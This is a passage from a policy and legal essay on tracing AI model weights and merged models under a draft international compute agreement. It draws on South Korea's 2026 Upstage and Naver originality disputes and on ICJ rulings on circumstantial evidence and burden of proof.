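Anyone who has a developer's training data and knows the order in which the model was trained on it can run a more exact test. Models retain faint traces of that order, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses them to test whether another model, or even a text, is independent of the developer's model. Developers are often reluctant to disclose their data, but under the draft agreement the technical body would already have it for every reported run.

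The reports on those runs would also solve much of the problem of missing candidates, because investigators could compare a suspect model with every declared model whose weights are public. Models made by non-parties or before the agreement would still be missing unless someone added them.

### What developers declare

Public declarations are weaker evidence of a model's origins. Hugging Face, the main platform for open-weight models, lets developers name the model they built on, but this is optional and nobody verifies what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier survey of the platform in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent model.

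Popular models are better documented. Chae and colleagues found a model card, the page that describes a model, for 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models. But the cards rarely disclose in any standard way how other models influenced the one described, for example by generating its training text. A merged model can also inherit gaps in its parents' documentation. An assembler might honestly list all three parents without knowing that one was itself a merge.

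Whenever someone uploads a model, a platform could run a check like modelDNA's, which takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. The platform could then ask the uploader about any related model missing from the model card. This would catch honest omissions and careless evasion.

### South Korea's dispute over reused weights

In January 2026, South Korea had to settle questions like these in a publicly funded government competition to build a national AI model. The rules required the five competing teams to train their models from scratch. Within a few days, critics accused two of the teams of reusing Chinese weights.

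The first accusation came on 1 January, when Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another AI company, claimed that Upstage had derived its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found that certain parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep the signals inside a network within a stable range, were 96.8% similar.

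Upstage answered the next day at a session in Seoul for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online. It showed its training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), Digital Today reports. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the weights in question made up about 0.0004% of the model and tend to be similar in all language models.

A small example supports his point. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and often stay positive. The lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) differ from 1 in different ways, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. A score of 96.8% therefore means little until someone has measured the scores of unrelated models. Ko apologised on 3 January and said he had published the claim before checking it further.

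The accusation against Naver Cloud was better founded. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that an analysis found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the image-processing component of Naver's model and that of Alibaba's Qwen, and that Naver admitted using Qwen's component. Naver argued that the component was a minor part of its model and that the company had one of its own.

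On 15 January the science ministry eliminated Naver for failing the originality requirement. Ten outside specialists had reviewed all the teams' technical reports and training logs (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). The vice-minister said that Naver had named the borrowed components in its own report and had used their weights unchanged. The ministry did not consider Naver's later explanation because the evaluation had already begun (Asia Business Daily, *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria*, 2026). Naver accepted the decision. Upstage advanced to the second round and passed that round in August (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026).

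Both disputes began with similarity scores, but records and an admission settled them. The Naver case also depended more on what the rule meant than on the facts, and the ministry promised more detailed guidelines on the meaning of "from scratch". A compute agreement would need to specify in advance whether a parent model with a small share of a merge counts in full.

The ministry could demand records because the teams wanted its support, but in a dispute across borders, there may be nobody with that power. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of a Huawei model and those of an Alibaba model, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

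### Why a shared ancestor says little about a plan

If investigators establish that the merge in E contains the models from B, C and D, and that all three descend from A's, they still know almost nothing about whether the developers had a common plan. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports that Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August, 46.8% of them built on Qwen. Three of these models picked at random would all be based on Qwen about 10% of the time.

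For the parents of a merge, the coincidence is weaker still. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if there was a plan than if there was none:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | plan) / P(evidence | no plan).

A shared ancestor is weak evidence that a merged model came from coordination. Merging works much better when the parent models share an ancestor, so partners and a stranger would both choose such parents. The probability of finding a shared ancestor is therefore close to 1 in either case, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities. Closer similarity doesn't help much either. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of measuring similarity between weights, and all four gave high scores to models with a common base.

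Other kinds of evidence could be stronger, though most also have innocent explanations. The assessments below are inferences from the rules on concerted action and from how merging works.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | What would make it stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact between the developers | Open-source developers often discuss their work | Private messages that divide up skills or compute |
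| Common funding | One investor or grant programme may support many laboratories | A contract that requires each laboratory to supply part of a joint model |
| Unusual design choices in common | Developers copy published methods | An unpublished choice that is useful mainly for merging |
| Timing | A new base model prompts many releases at once | A run that relies on a model nobody has released yet |
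| Plans filed before the runs | Developers reuse standard code | Code that merges the planned models and tests the result |

Weights can provide evidence of unusual design choices that suggest coordination. Suppose the developer in B changed only the first third of the network's layers, the one in C only the middle third, and the one in D only the last. An assembler could then combine all three changes at full strength without conflict. Developers sometimes freeze layers to save computing, but three developers working independently would be unlikely to divide a network this neatly. If each had announced its choice before the next one started, the later developers might have adapted to the earlier ones. A private agreement would be a much more likely explanation if all three training runs had started before any announcement.

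### Records that inspectors would already have

Investigators of secret agreements usually have to reconstruct the plan afterwards. In the five-state case, though, the home states had to report all four runs in advance, so inspectors would hold dated code and data from before the merged model existed.

Investigators could look for signs that one developer knew another's unpublished plans. The code filed for D's run might refer to a model that C's developer had not yet released, or it might average D's model with the other two and score the result. D's training data might also leave out exactly the skills assigned to B and C, although any specialist model's data will leave out a great deal. Compute figures just below the limit would be weak evidence, since any developer has a reason to use most of what the rules allow.

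Developers who wanted to hide a plan could keep such traces out of their filings and do the joint testing elsewhere, since testing a merge takes little compute. The agreement could make this riskier by requiring each developer to declare whether it expects to combine its model with others, and with whom. A false answer would itself be a breach, and much easier to prove than the whole plan. Employees could also report a false answer. Scher and colleagues already rely on interviews and whistleblowers to verify the draft's restrictions on research, and inspectors could use the same methods here.

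### How the International Court of Justice treats proof

Evidence against a government is harder to get, because much of it is on that government's territory. The International Court of Justice dealt with this problem in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not investigate freely in Albania, so the Court allowed it to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. Such evidence has special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion, but it must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

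Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The Court concluded from this indirect evidence that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn ships. Britain also relied on indirect evidence to allege that Yugoslav vessels had laid the mines in collusion with Albania, but the Court held that so grave a charge required more certainty.

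The argument about knowledge would be weak against state E, because someone can average three files on a computer that no official ever sees, whereas minelaying was visible from the Albanian coast. The Court also held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of an unlawful act there, or shift the burden of proof. The argument would be stronger against the home states, whose officials had the training plans. If D's filing contained code for merging the three models, D could hardly deny that it had notice of the plan.

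In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The Court has not ruled on which standard would apply to a breach of a compute limit. A charge that several governments secretly built a superintelligence together would surely be among the gravest. The charge that E never passed a law on merging would be less serious, and most of the proof would come from E's statute book.

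The *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 shows the risk of relying on a technical match alone. An American frigate had hit a mine in the Persian Gulf in 1988, and other mines in the area had serial numbers from the same series as mines found on an Iranian ship. The International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive, but not conclusive. Similarly, a match between two models' weights may show very reliably where the weights came from, but not who combined them or on whose orders.

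### Who should bear the burden of proof

A party that alleges a fact before the International Court of Justice normally has to prove it. The Court has applied this rule flexibly where the other side holds the documents. In *Diallo* (2010), it noted that a public authority can generally show that it followed required procedures by producing its records, whereas an individual may be unable to prove that the authority did not follow them. A compute agreement could likewise place each burden of proof on whoever can meet it most easily.

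The assembler should have to show which parents it used, because it knows the recipe. Anyone can repeat a plain average and compare the result with the published model number by number. A recipe with random steps, such as DARE, can be repeated too if the assembler kept the random seed (the number that determines those steps). An exact match would show that the assembler left nothing out at that stage. It could still cheat by merging two models first and presenting the result as a single parent, so the authorities would also need records for each parent.

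An assembler who refuses to disclose the recipe should have to take the model down until the question is settled. For older models with no documented parents, the assembler should only have to report what it can reasonably find out.

The authorities should have to prove that developers had a common plan, because developers cannot prove that they never spoke to one another. Inspectors should be able to demand an explanation when the filings look suspicious, and they could draw conclusions from a refusal to answer. But a refusal alone should not be enough to prove a plan, since a developer may have trade secrets to protect. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders, citing secrecy, and the International Court of Justice declined to hold this against it.

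A state accused of carelessness should have to produce its laws and inspection records, because other governments may be unable to get them. The accusing state should still have to show that the merged model existed, that its total compute exceeded the limit, and that some of the work took place under the accused state's jurisdiction.

The amount of proof required should also depend on what the authorities want to do. A similarity score well above the level for unrelated models should be enough to ask for records. Penalties should require a confirmed list of parent models and, in cases of joint training, either direct evidence of a plan or facts that have no other plausible explanation. The draft agreement's standard for protective actions, "credible evidence", is too vague to justify military force, especially when the evidence may begin with a percentage like the one that misled people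 about Upstage.
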